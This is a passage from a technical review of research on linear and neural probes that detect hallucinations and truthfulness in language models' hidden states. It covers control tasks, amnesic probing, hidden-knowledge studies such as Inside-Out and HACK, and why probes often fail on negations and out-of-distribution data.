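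The table shows how well probes detected LLaMA-2-13B's own errors. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination and the share of hallucinated answers that the probe flags.

| Task | Trained on the model's errors | Trained on artificial errors | Random guessing at the best rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
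| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The probe trained on artificial errors scored 0.99 on errors of the same kind but did no better than guessing on restaurant descriptions. The 0.99 score alone would greatly overstate how well the probe detects real hallucinations.

Probe scores on a model's own answers vary a lot. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their AUROC was about 0.76 on TriviaQA for all three models, 0.70 to 0.82 on a set of maths problems, and 0.51 to 0.74 on medical exam questions. The 0.51 came from the smallest model and is close to guessing.

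Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report much higher figures for names, dates and other details in long answers by Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe reached 0.90 and a small neural network 0.95. However, their table gives the same values for AUROC and accuracy to four decimal places. The two measures would hardly ever match that closely, so at least one column is probably wrong.

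### What near-perfect separation can mean

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the most striking recent scores. It compares probes with sampling methods, which measure how much a model's repeated answers vary, on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models were compressed to fit on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Each dataset had 400 items, half of them true. The table gives the linear probe's AUROC range across the three models and the best AUROC of any sampling method on any model.

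| Dataset | Linear probe | Best sampling method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.541 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.997–0.998 | 0.529 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.527 |
| Simple facts such as capitals | 0.998–1.000 | 0.528 |

The datasets, not the models, supplied the answers, and the probes read the models' hidden states at the end of each one. The sampling methods didn't use these answers. They drew new ones from the question alone, so when a question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, their scores couldn't distinguish the two. An AUROC near 0.5 was therefore inevitable, and Aiersilan acknowledges that it reflects the set-up and not a weakness of sampling.

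OpenHalDet suggests how much this matters, because its detectors scored answers that the models had written. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA led SelfCheckGPT by only 0.10 in OpenHalDet, while Aiersilan's probe led the best sampling method by 0.40. The studies also differ in other ways.

The near-perfect scores may have simpler explanations than a representation of truth. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval, while the right ones came from an existing dataset, so a probe could do well by recognising ChatGPT's style. Another of Aiersilan's results on HaluEval fits this explanation. A measure of how widely the last token's attention spreads over the text reached 0.87 to 0.94 in the first layer. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the supporting passage when the answer is right, but the first layer has done little processing, so a difference in length or wording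 could also produce this result.

The simple-facts set is built from only 78 facts, each with one true and one false statement. That makes 156 statements, so a set of 400 must repeat many of them or use several wrong answers for the same fact. Some test statements were probably in the training data too. Aiersilan also seems to have picked the best layer by its score on the test items, which numbered only about 80 per dataset. This would raise all the probe scores a little.

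A small neural network scored at most about 0.01 higher than the linear probe. Aiersilan takes this as evidence that the truthfulness signal is roughly linear. That may be right, but a linear probe could just as easily pick up a difference in style. The scores on TruthfulQA and FEVER are more informative. They show that these models' middle layers carry a good deal of information about whether a supplied answer is right, though detecting the models' own hallucinations is a different task.

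### Information that is present but unused

A probe may find information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use. That doesn't matter for a detector that warns users about likely errors, but it does for the claim that a model "knows" it is lying. Azaria and Mitchell's title, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", goes further than their experiment supports, because they didn't test whether the model used the information their probe found.

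A probe with enough parameters can learn a task by itself, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the information is present in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from an older language model's hidden states. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The labels had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could only memorise them. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

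| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network learned random labels almost as well, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the hidden states. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, it is unclear whether a probe has relied on irrelevant features. This is one reason to prefer linear probes for studying a model, even when a network detects slightly more errors.

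Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check by shuffling their true and false labels. Their network reached 62.5% accuracy on the shuffled training data and 86.4% with the real labels, so it could memorise to some extent but was also using a real pattern. Shuffling all the labels can't show whether that pattern is truth or something correlated with it.

Shuffling labels only among similar examples can help show whether a probe relies on a confounding feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would help it solve a task when copied into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat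 it by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A truthfulness study could similarly shuffle labels only among answers of similar length or from the same source.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the probe's direction from the hidden states, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

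| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could read both properties well, but removing the phrase information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues removed the phrase information only from the last layer in this test, so BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

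The comparison with random removal also matters. Erasing part-of-speech information removed 585 directions, and removing that many at random already lowered BERT's score by 38 points. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated such tests and found that random removal did more damage than the original method in two of three cases. Two newer removal methods didn't have this problem, so they are a better choice for testing truth directions.

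Marks and Tegmark tested whether Llama 2 uses the truth information in its hidden states by adding such information rather than removing it. They gave the model statements about Spanish words to complete with "TRUE" or "FALSE", and added a truth direction to the hidden states of the false ones. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.42. The effect is then (0.42 + 0.6) / 1.2 = 0.85.

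In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction computed from statements about cities and the negations of those statements had an effect of 0.85. The logistic regression direction from the same data had an effect of only 0.33, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. So probes with similar accuracy can find directions that differ greatly in how strongly they affect the model's output.

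One of Marks and Tegmark's controls makes this result harder to interpret. The difference-of-means direction between likely and unlikely text classifies truth poorly, but it still had an effect of 0.70. They couldn't fully explain this, but suggest it may be because true statements about Spanish words are also more probable. The prompt also asked the model to judge each statement, and a model might use a truth direction for that but not when it answers an ordinary question. Inference-Time Intervention, which uses probes to choose which attention heads to shift, tests the effect on ordinary answers.

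## Do these models know more than they say?

A probe sometimes picks out the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. Li, Patel and colleagues reported a gap of about 40 percentage points on TruthfulQA between a probe's accuracy and LLaMA-7B's own, and Orgad and colleagues found models that encoded the right answer while giving a wrong one. Results like these led to the claim that language models know more than they say, meaning that a score computed from a model's hidden states ranks correct answers above wrong ones more often than any score computed from its output. The best evidence comes from questions about obscure facts. Multiple-choice tests are weaker evidence because the result can depend on how researchers ask the model for its answer.

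### Ranking pairs of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim into something researchers can measure. They take one question, with a set of correct answers (including different wordings) and a set of plausible wrong ones, and pair every correct answer with every wrong one. Any method of scoring answers then gets a value

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

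K is calculated in almost the same way as AUROC, except that it covers one question at a time and counts a tie as a failure. A detector can reach a good AUROC on a whole dataset just by recognising which questions are hard, but that doesn't help with K, because all the answers belong to the same question.

External scores use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three of them: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), which is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Their internal score is the output of a linear probe on the hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal score's average K is significantly higher than that of every external score.

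One question for Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
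| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Scoring answers by the probability of generating them puts "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" but puts "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Scoring them by P(True) puts "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and puts "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

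"Knowledge" here means only ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The probe gives "Volvo" a probability of 0.08, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones.

### Answers that never came up in 1,000 attempts

The full study used about 1,700 questions on four subjects: people's spouses, product manufacturers, record labels and book authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. A judge model graded the answers, and the researchers added the reference answer by hand if the model had not produced it.

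A trained probe might learn facts from its training data instead of reading them from the model. To prevent this, the researchers kept the people, products and companies in the test questions and answers out of the training set.

The probe beat every external score for all three models on all four subjects. The relative gap averaged 40% and was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. For example, if the best external score ranks half of the pairs correctly, a relative gap of 40% means the probe ranks 70% correctly. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3 32B, the gap was 12.5%. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models were better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one.

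For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that the model had never given the correct answer in any other wording and that the reference answer's probability was below 1%. That is about one in eight of the questions the model never answered correctly. Random ranking would match this rate only if each of these questions had about seven wrong candidates, and 1,000 samples probably produced many more.

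This knowledge is hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues picked the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers and 22.3% for the sampled answer with the highest probability. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the missing reference answers to the candidates, but a real user doesn't have those.

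*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar pattern for numbers. A linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, using a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model did in its text, especially when the statistics were less common. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

In both studies, as in OpenHalDet, the method that read hidden states was trained on labelled examples, while the method that used the model's output was not. The definition in *Inside-Out* also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three. Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because a better probe might find more knowledge. But better questioning might also get the model to express more of that knowledge, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%.

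### Ignorance and errors despite knowledge

If a model can fail to state a fact it has learned, its hallucinations have at least two causes, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between hallucinations that come from ignorance and those that occur even though the model can give the right answer. It tests Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

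Simhi and colleagues first asked each question six times, after three worked examples. On TriviaQA, the models gave the correct answer all six times for about 66% of the questions and never gave it for about 30%. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 32% and 63%. Few questions fell in between. If a model never gave the correct answer, they classified its errors on that question as ignorance.

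They then changed the prompt for questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, some gave it a persona or imitated an ordinary user's request, and one described a student who only needs to pass a test. The models gave wrong answers to 4–6% of these questions from TriviaQA and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

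The wording of the instructions may not have caused all these errors, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three. The errors still show that changing the prompt can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Some errors came with high certainty, so a detector that looks for uncertainty would probably miss them.

Simhi and colleagues checked their classification with steering, adding a vector to the output of selected attention heads. Steering can't supply a fact the model never learned, so it should mainly help with errors the model makes despite knowing the answer. It corrected 13–21% of those errors, compared with 5–7% of the errors from ignorance. The difference supports the classification, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

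*HACK* and *Inside-Out* measure knowledge differently. *HACK* counts a fact as known if the model states it reliably under one prompt, so the errors it classifies as made despite knowledge don't require hidden knowledge. Suppose Gemma never produces the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but its hidden states rank that answer first. *Inside-Out* would count the fact as known, while the test in *HACK* would almost certainly classify the error as ignorance. This could be one reason steering corrected a few of the answers attributed to ignorance.

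Different models mostly made errors despite knowledge on different questions. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The similarity was between 0.09 and 0.16 for errors despite knowledge. For the facts that two models knew, it was about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

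Some of the disagreement is probably instability, since the same model with two kinds of prompt had a similarity of only 0.29 to 0.47. The models' errors are also somewhat related, since two models that each failed on a random 10% of the questions would have an expected similarity of about 0.05. Still, a list of questions that Llama gets wrong despite knowing the answers would be a poor guide to Gemma's errors, so researchers need to build such test sets separately for each model.

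### What counts as the model's own answer?

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states contain more information about correct answers than models use. Their main evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, so it depends on how they measured the models' answers.

Researchers tested five chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they took the right and wrong answers to 50 questions and subtracted the mean hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. On new questions, they chose the answer whose hidden state lay furthest along this difference-of-means direction.

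Using the direction to choose answers worked far better than using the models' own probabilities. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, it gave the correct answer 80% of the time with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 48% for the probabilities. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 80.4% and 28.7%.

The probabilities came from cloze scoring. As *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains, cloze scoring adds each option to the question separately and measures its probability, without showing the model the others. A correct answer in unusual wording can therefore get a lower probability than a wrong answer in common wording. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B and so on, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability. This is much closer to how people normally ask a chat model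 a multiple-choice question.

Armstrong and colleagues used cloze scoring as their baseline, so their results don't show how the direction would compare with lettered scoring. That comparison matters because a model that knows more than it says should fail to give the answer even when asked in a suitable way, and a model that gives the correct answer a low probability on its own may still choose its letter from a list. Lettered scoring isn't a perfectly fair comparison either, since it lets the model compare the options while the direction scores each one separately.

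The large gains on TruthfulQA may have another cause. In the three smallest models, a direction computed from TruthfulQA examples raised accuracy by 38 to 45 points, but one computed from ARC-Challenge raised it by only 5 to 13. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness along different directions. True and false answers in TruthfulQA may also differ in wording, for example because the true ones are more cautious, and the direction may reflect that difference. Computing a direction from the answers alone would help to test this.

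In another experiment, using the direction did not improve accuracy. When Qwen, Llama or Gemma chooses from supplied options, the right answer is always among them, but users mostly ask open questions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to pick one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, slightly less than the 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have scored 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the result to the different format of the answers, which is plausible.

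Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that the advantage of hidden states depends on the benchmark. They tested 11 models on answers supplied by the datasets. Their probes far outperformed P(True) and semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, but only matched them on standard question answering. They explicitly avoid claiming that internal signals are better in general. They checked that answer length and other surface features didn't explain their TruthfulQA result, but those checks may miss some differences in wording between true and false answers.

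The weakness of cloze scoring matters less for *Inside-Out*, because that study also used P(True), which prompts the model to judge each answer directly. But the model never saw the competing answers together in any of the external scoring, so it is unclear how much of the 40% gap would remain if Gemma could see "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" side by side.

### Comparing a probe with a classifier that never sees the model

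A probe can also predict whether an answer is right by detecting how hard the question is, which can be judged from the text alone. Questions about obscure people, for example, are harder than questions about capital cities. Researchers therefore need to compare the probe with a classifier that gets the same text but not the model's hidden states. If that classifier does as well, the probe's score is not evidence of privileged access, meaning information available only from inside the model.

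*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared predictions based on a model's hidden states with predictions based only on the prompt. Hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by about 3 percentage points at most over the best prompt-only baseline, which was within the noise. They helped clearly more in predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. This makes sense because refusing is the model's own behavior, while correctness also depends on facts the model may never have learned.

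Other tests have found small gains from using hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to a detector that already used information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, it rose by 0.004 or less. That task left little room for improvement, since knowing only which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

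Another way to run the control is to give the question to a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model such as Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question correctly. One probe used Llama's hidden states at the end of the question, and others used those of Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 7B for the same question. On the full test sets, Llama's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage over those of the other models.

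That could be because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a signal about Gemma's success also predicts Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, the model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage on factual questions but none on maths problems. The factual advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score.

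The factual advantage is statistically reliable but tiny. In a version of the experiment that also included Qwen3 32B, the reported differences for Gemma on TriviaQA imply an average AUROC of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50, equivalent to guessing, for the best outside probe.

This experiment tests whether a model's hidden states show that it is about to make a mistake, which is different from whether they identify the right answer. A classifier that sees only the question can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because it would give every answer to a question the same score. The appropriate control for those results is a classifier that sees the question and the answer but doesn't know the facts. In the Volvo example, a classifier that only looked for words shared by the question and the answer would also rank all eight pairs correctly. Shared surnames might help with questions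 about spouses. But shared words should rarely help with questions about authors or record labels, and the probe beat the external scores on those too.

### When a second model reads the hidden states

Some researchers replace the probe with a whole language model, which takes another model's hidden states as input and describes them in words. The describing model has learned many facts of its own, so it might answer from those instead of the hidden states. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on facts such as which currency the United States uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method was right 64% of the time. A copy of Llama given only the text of the question also scored 64%.

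They then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, which could not have been in the reader's own training data. Both methods scored zero. In a follow-up test with at most ten possible values per attribute, a simple linear probe was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the hidden states contained some of the new knowledge that the readers did not extract. In another dataset, the researchers had shuffled realistic attributes among the people. The readers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned, because the answers were mostly based on associations with each person's name.

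A model might be able to report on its own hidden states more accurately than an observer without access to them could. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, examined experiments that seemed to show this. For privileged access, they require a label to depend on the model's hidden states in a way that nobody can recover from the input alone. The input determines an unaltered model's hidden states, so anyone with the weights could recompute them. In practice, the test is therefore whether a simple classifier without the weights can predict the label.

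In one experiment, researchers measured whether a model's hidden states favoured a fact it had learned or a contradictory claim in the prompt. They sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from examples. For the learned fact, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context. The classifier was right 57% of the time.

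In another experiment, Llama 3.1 models were given sentences labeled by a probe that detected ethical violations from the models' own hidden states. The models then predicted the labels of new sentences well above chance, but they could have done this from the meaning of the sentences alone. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its output still came from the hidden states but no longer had an obvious meaning. The models' accuracy then fell close to that of always choosing the most common label.

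## Do truthfulness probes work outside their training data?

Truthfulness probes usually lose much of their accuracy on data unlike their training data, and some do no better than guessing. Researchers measure this with an out-of-distribution test, in which they train a probe on one kind of data and test it on another. Probes transfer best between similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, and often fail on kinds of falsehood they weren't trained on.

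### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave an early warning that these probes may fail outside their training data, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network, for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true. The table gives the accuracy range across the three layers they tried.

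| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated, with no negated statements in training | Negated, with some in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

In the last column, the training data included the ordinary versions of the test statements, along with negated statements on the other topic.

A probe that had learned nothing would get about half of the negated statements right. An accuracy of 37% means the probe had learned a feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The close association that Marks and Tegmark describe would fit this pattern, because "earth" and "sun" are associated whether or not the sentence denies a link between them.

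CCS, the method that needs no labels, also failed. Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs made of a statement and its negation. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. These outputs give a very low CCS loss, but the probe had learned to detect negation, and its accuracy was 55%.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a probe generalizes depends heavily on the layer. They trained linear probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both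 kinds of statement. The model seems to represent something tied to the wording in early layers and the truth of the sentence only later.

This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they read layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their model was older, and their statements were more varied than sentences about cities.

More varied training data can rule out some shortcuts, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can rule out all of them. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say, so a probe could do well on them by detecting any of these properties instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels a cow on sand as a camel.

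### Transfer within a skill

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested how well probes transferred between ten datasets, using answers written by the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The datasets covered trivia, film roles, maths, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews.

The probes worked better when they read the hidden state at the part of the answer that makes it right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With the chat version of Mistral on TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 at the last token to 0.85. A probe that read only the end of the question reached 0.76, so some of the signal probably reflects how hard the question is for the model.

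When each probe was tested on the other datasets, most AUROCs were above 0.5. That means little by itself, because any AUROC below 0.5 was reversed, as in OpenHalDet. The probes were therefore compared with a simple baseline that needs no training, the lowest raw score the model gave to any token in the key part of its answer. The probes rarely beat this baseline on datasets they weren't trained on.

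Most of the exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, and among three sets of common-sense problems. Probes trained on TriviaQA also transferred to maths problems, which Orgad and colleagues couldn't explain. They conclude that models represent several kinds of truth separately. Poulis and colleagues, who used supplied statements, also found that probes trained on simple facts about cities transferred poorly to statements that require counting or arithmetic, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names.

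"LLMs Know More Than They Show", by Orgad and colleagues, takes its title from a result with probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. Their transfer results suggest that a probe would usually help less on a task that needs different skills.

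### Detectors that recognised the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) shows how a detector can score well for the wrong reason. Its main dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers that models wrote from source material in the prompt, in which human annotators marked hallucinations. The dataset covers question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into text.

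Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summarisation. The researchers therefore built a "naïve" classifier that calls every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer correct, and it reached an AUROC of 0.71. Published scores on the same test were 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 to 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP, a leading detector based on a model's attention and internal states. The data-to-text prompts use a distinctive JSON format, which a linear probe on the last layer recognised perfectly. Within single tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored only 0.40 to 0.64.

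They then applied the detectors to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives the results they reported for the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD after fitting to RAGTruth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

ReDeEP's settings have to be tuned, though it isn't a trained probe, and they didn't transfer reliably either. For Llama 3 8B on a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

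Some of these figures may overstate how badly the probes failed. For logistic regression on two of the RAGTruth tasks, the reported AUROC and recall are identical to four decimal places. This would happen if the researchers had computed AUROC from the classifier's yes-or-no predictions instead of its scores, and averaged recall over both classes. A badly placed cut-off could then push the AUROC towards 0.5 even if the probe still ranked the answers well. However, SAPLMA also fell close to chance, and its figures don't show this pattern.

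RAGTruth is also difficult for probes even when they are tested on the task they were trained on. When Dubanowska and colleagues fitted logistic regression to a single task, using the layer that had worked best overall, it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on that task. This left little room for the score to fall on the other tasks, where it was 0.45 to 0.56.

### More realistic falsehoods

A language model would be unlikely to write many of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the earlier results with two base models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b. They then used each model's probabilities to choose more plausible falsehoods. For example, they replaced Cs, the original false symbol for the element tantalum, with Tm.

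The probes worked fairly well on the new statements. At Llama's best layer, a probe trained on the original statements classified about 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with about 77% for a probe trained on the new ones. The probes did much worse on the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy at the best layer averaged 59% for Llama and 58% for OPT, where guessing would give about 50%.

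A likely reason for that result is how Servedio and colleagues chose their questions. They had each model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time, so a probe couldn't do well by recognising hard questions, as it can on the full TriviaQA dataset. They also read the last token instead of the key part of the answer, which Orgad and colleagues found to be a weaker choice, and they had only about 5,000 sentences for each model. A change of data can't be the main reason, because they trained and tested the probes on the same kind of answers. The questions came from 14 quiz websites, and each test held out one website.

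### Why do probes fail?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why a probe might fail outside its training data. The probe may rely on surface cues in that data, such as the length of an answer. It may be too simple to capture how the model represents correctness. Or the model may have no general signal of correctness for any probe to find.

There is strong evidence that surface cues affect truthfulness probes' scores. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that a benchmark flaw, which arises when a model reads a supplied answer instead of writing its own, inflates AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used datasets. With this flaw controlled for, most detectors scored close to chance. SAPLMA and another trained probe still reached 0.91 on one benchmark, but no method scored above 0.57 on RAGTruth.

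The evidence that probes are too simple is weaker. SAPLMA is already a neural network, and it failed on negated statements and on SQuAD. Mrykhin and Malykh tried a more flexible method that adapts the prompt and trains a probe. They used three datasets, covering trivia, maths and medical exams, and trained on two before testing on the third. Neither this method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred robustly.

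To test whether a general signal exists, researchers have to determine whether a probe fails because of the probe itself or because of how the model represents truth. To do this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order, or translated them into French and Spanish, and retrained the probe after each change. If the model represented truth the same way however a statement was worded, a probe trained on the altered text should work as well as before.

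Probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements. Their scores fell as the model assigned the text lower probability, and the other datasets and model families showed the same trend. On MMLU, the scores fell even for questions the model answered correctly in their original form. This is good evidence that the representation itself is fragile. But a model may fail to understand a badly misspelt sentence, so these results don't show that different subjects lack a common truth signal.

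Some probes do transfer to new data. A probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026), which reads text written by other models, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question-answering data without being trained on it, although it did worse on dialogue and summaries.

### Adding "True" or "False" to the answer

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tested all three explanations in one experiment, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions, they sampled 32 answers and compared them with the reference answer. They then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the word was appropriate.

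This gives four classes. For the question of what solid carbon dioxide is commonly called, they could look like this.

| Answer | Added word | Does the word fit? | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry ice | True | yes | 1 |
| Dry ice | False | no | 0 |
| Liquid nitrogen | True | no | 0 |
| Liquid nitrogen | False | yes | 1 |

Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe trained in the usual way to predict correctness could reach 70% accuracy from length alone. With the four classes in equal numbers, half of the short answers are labeled 1 and half are labeled 0, so length alone doesn't predict the label. Neither does the added word alone, because "True" follows equally many right and wrong answers. To do better than chance, a probe has to combine the word with something about the answer.

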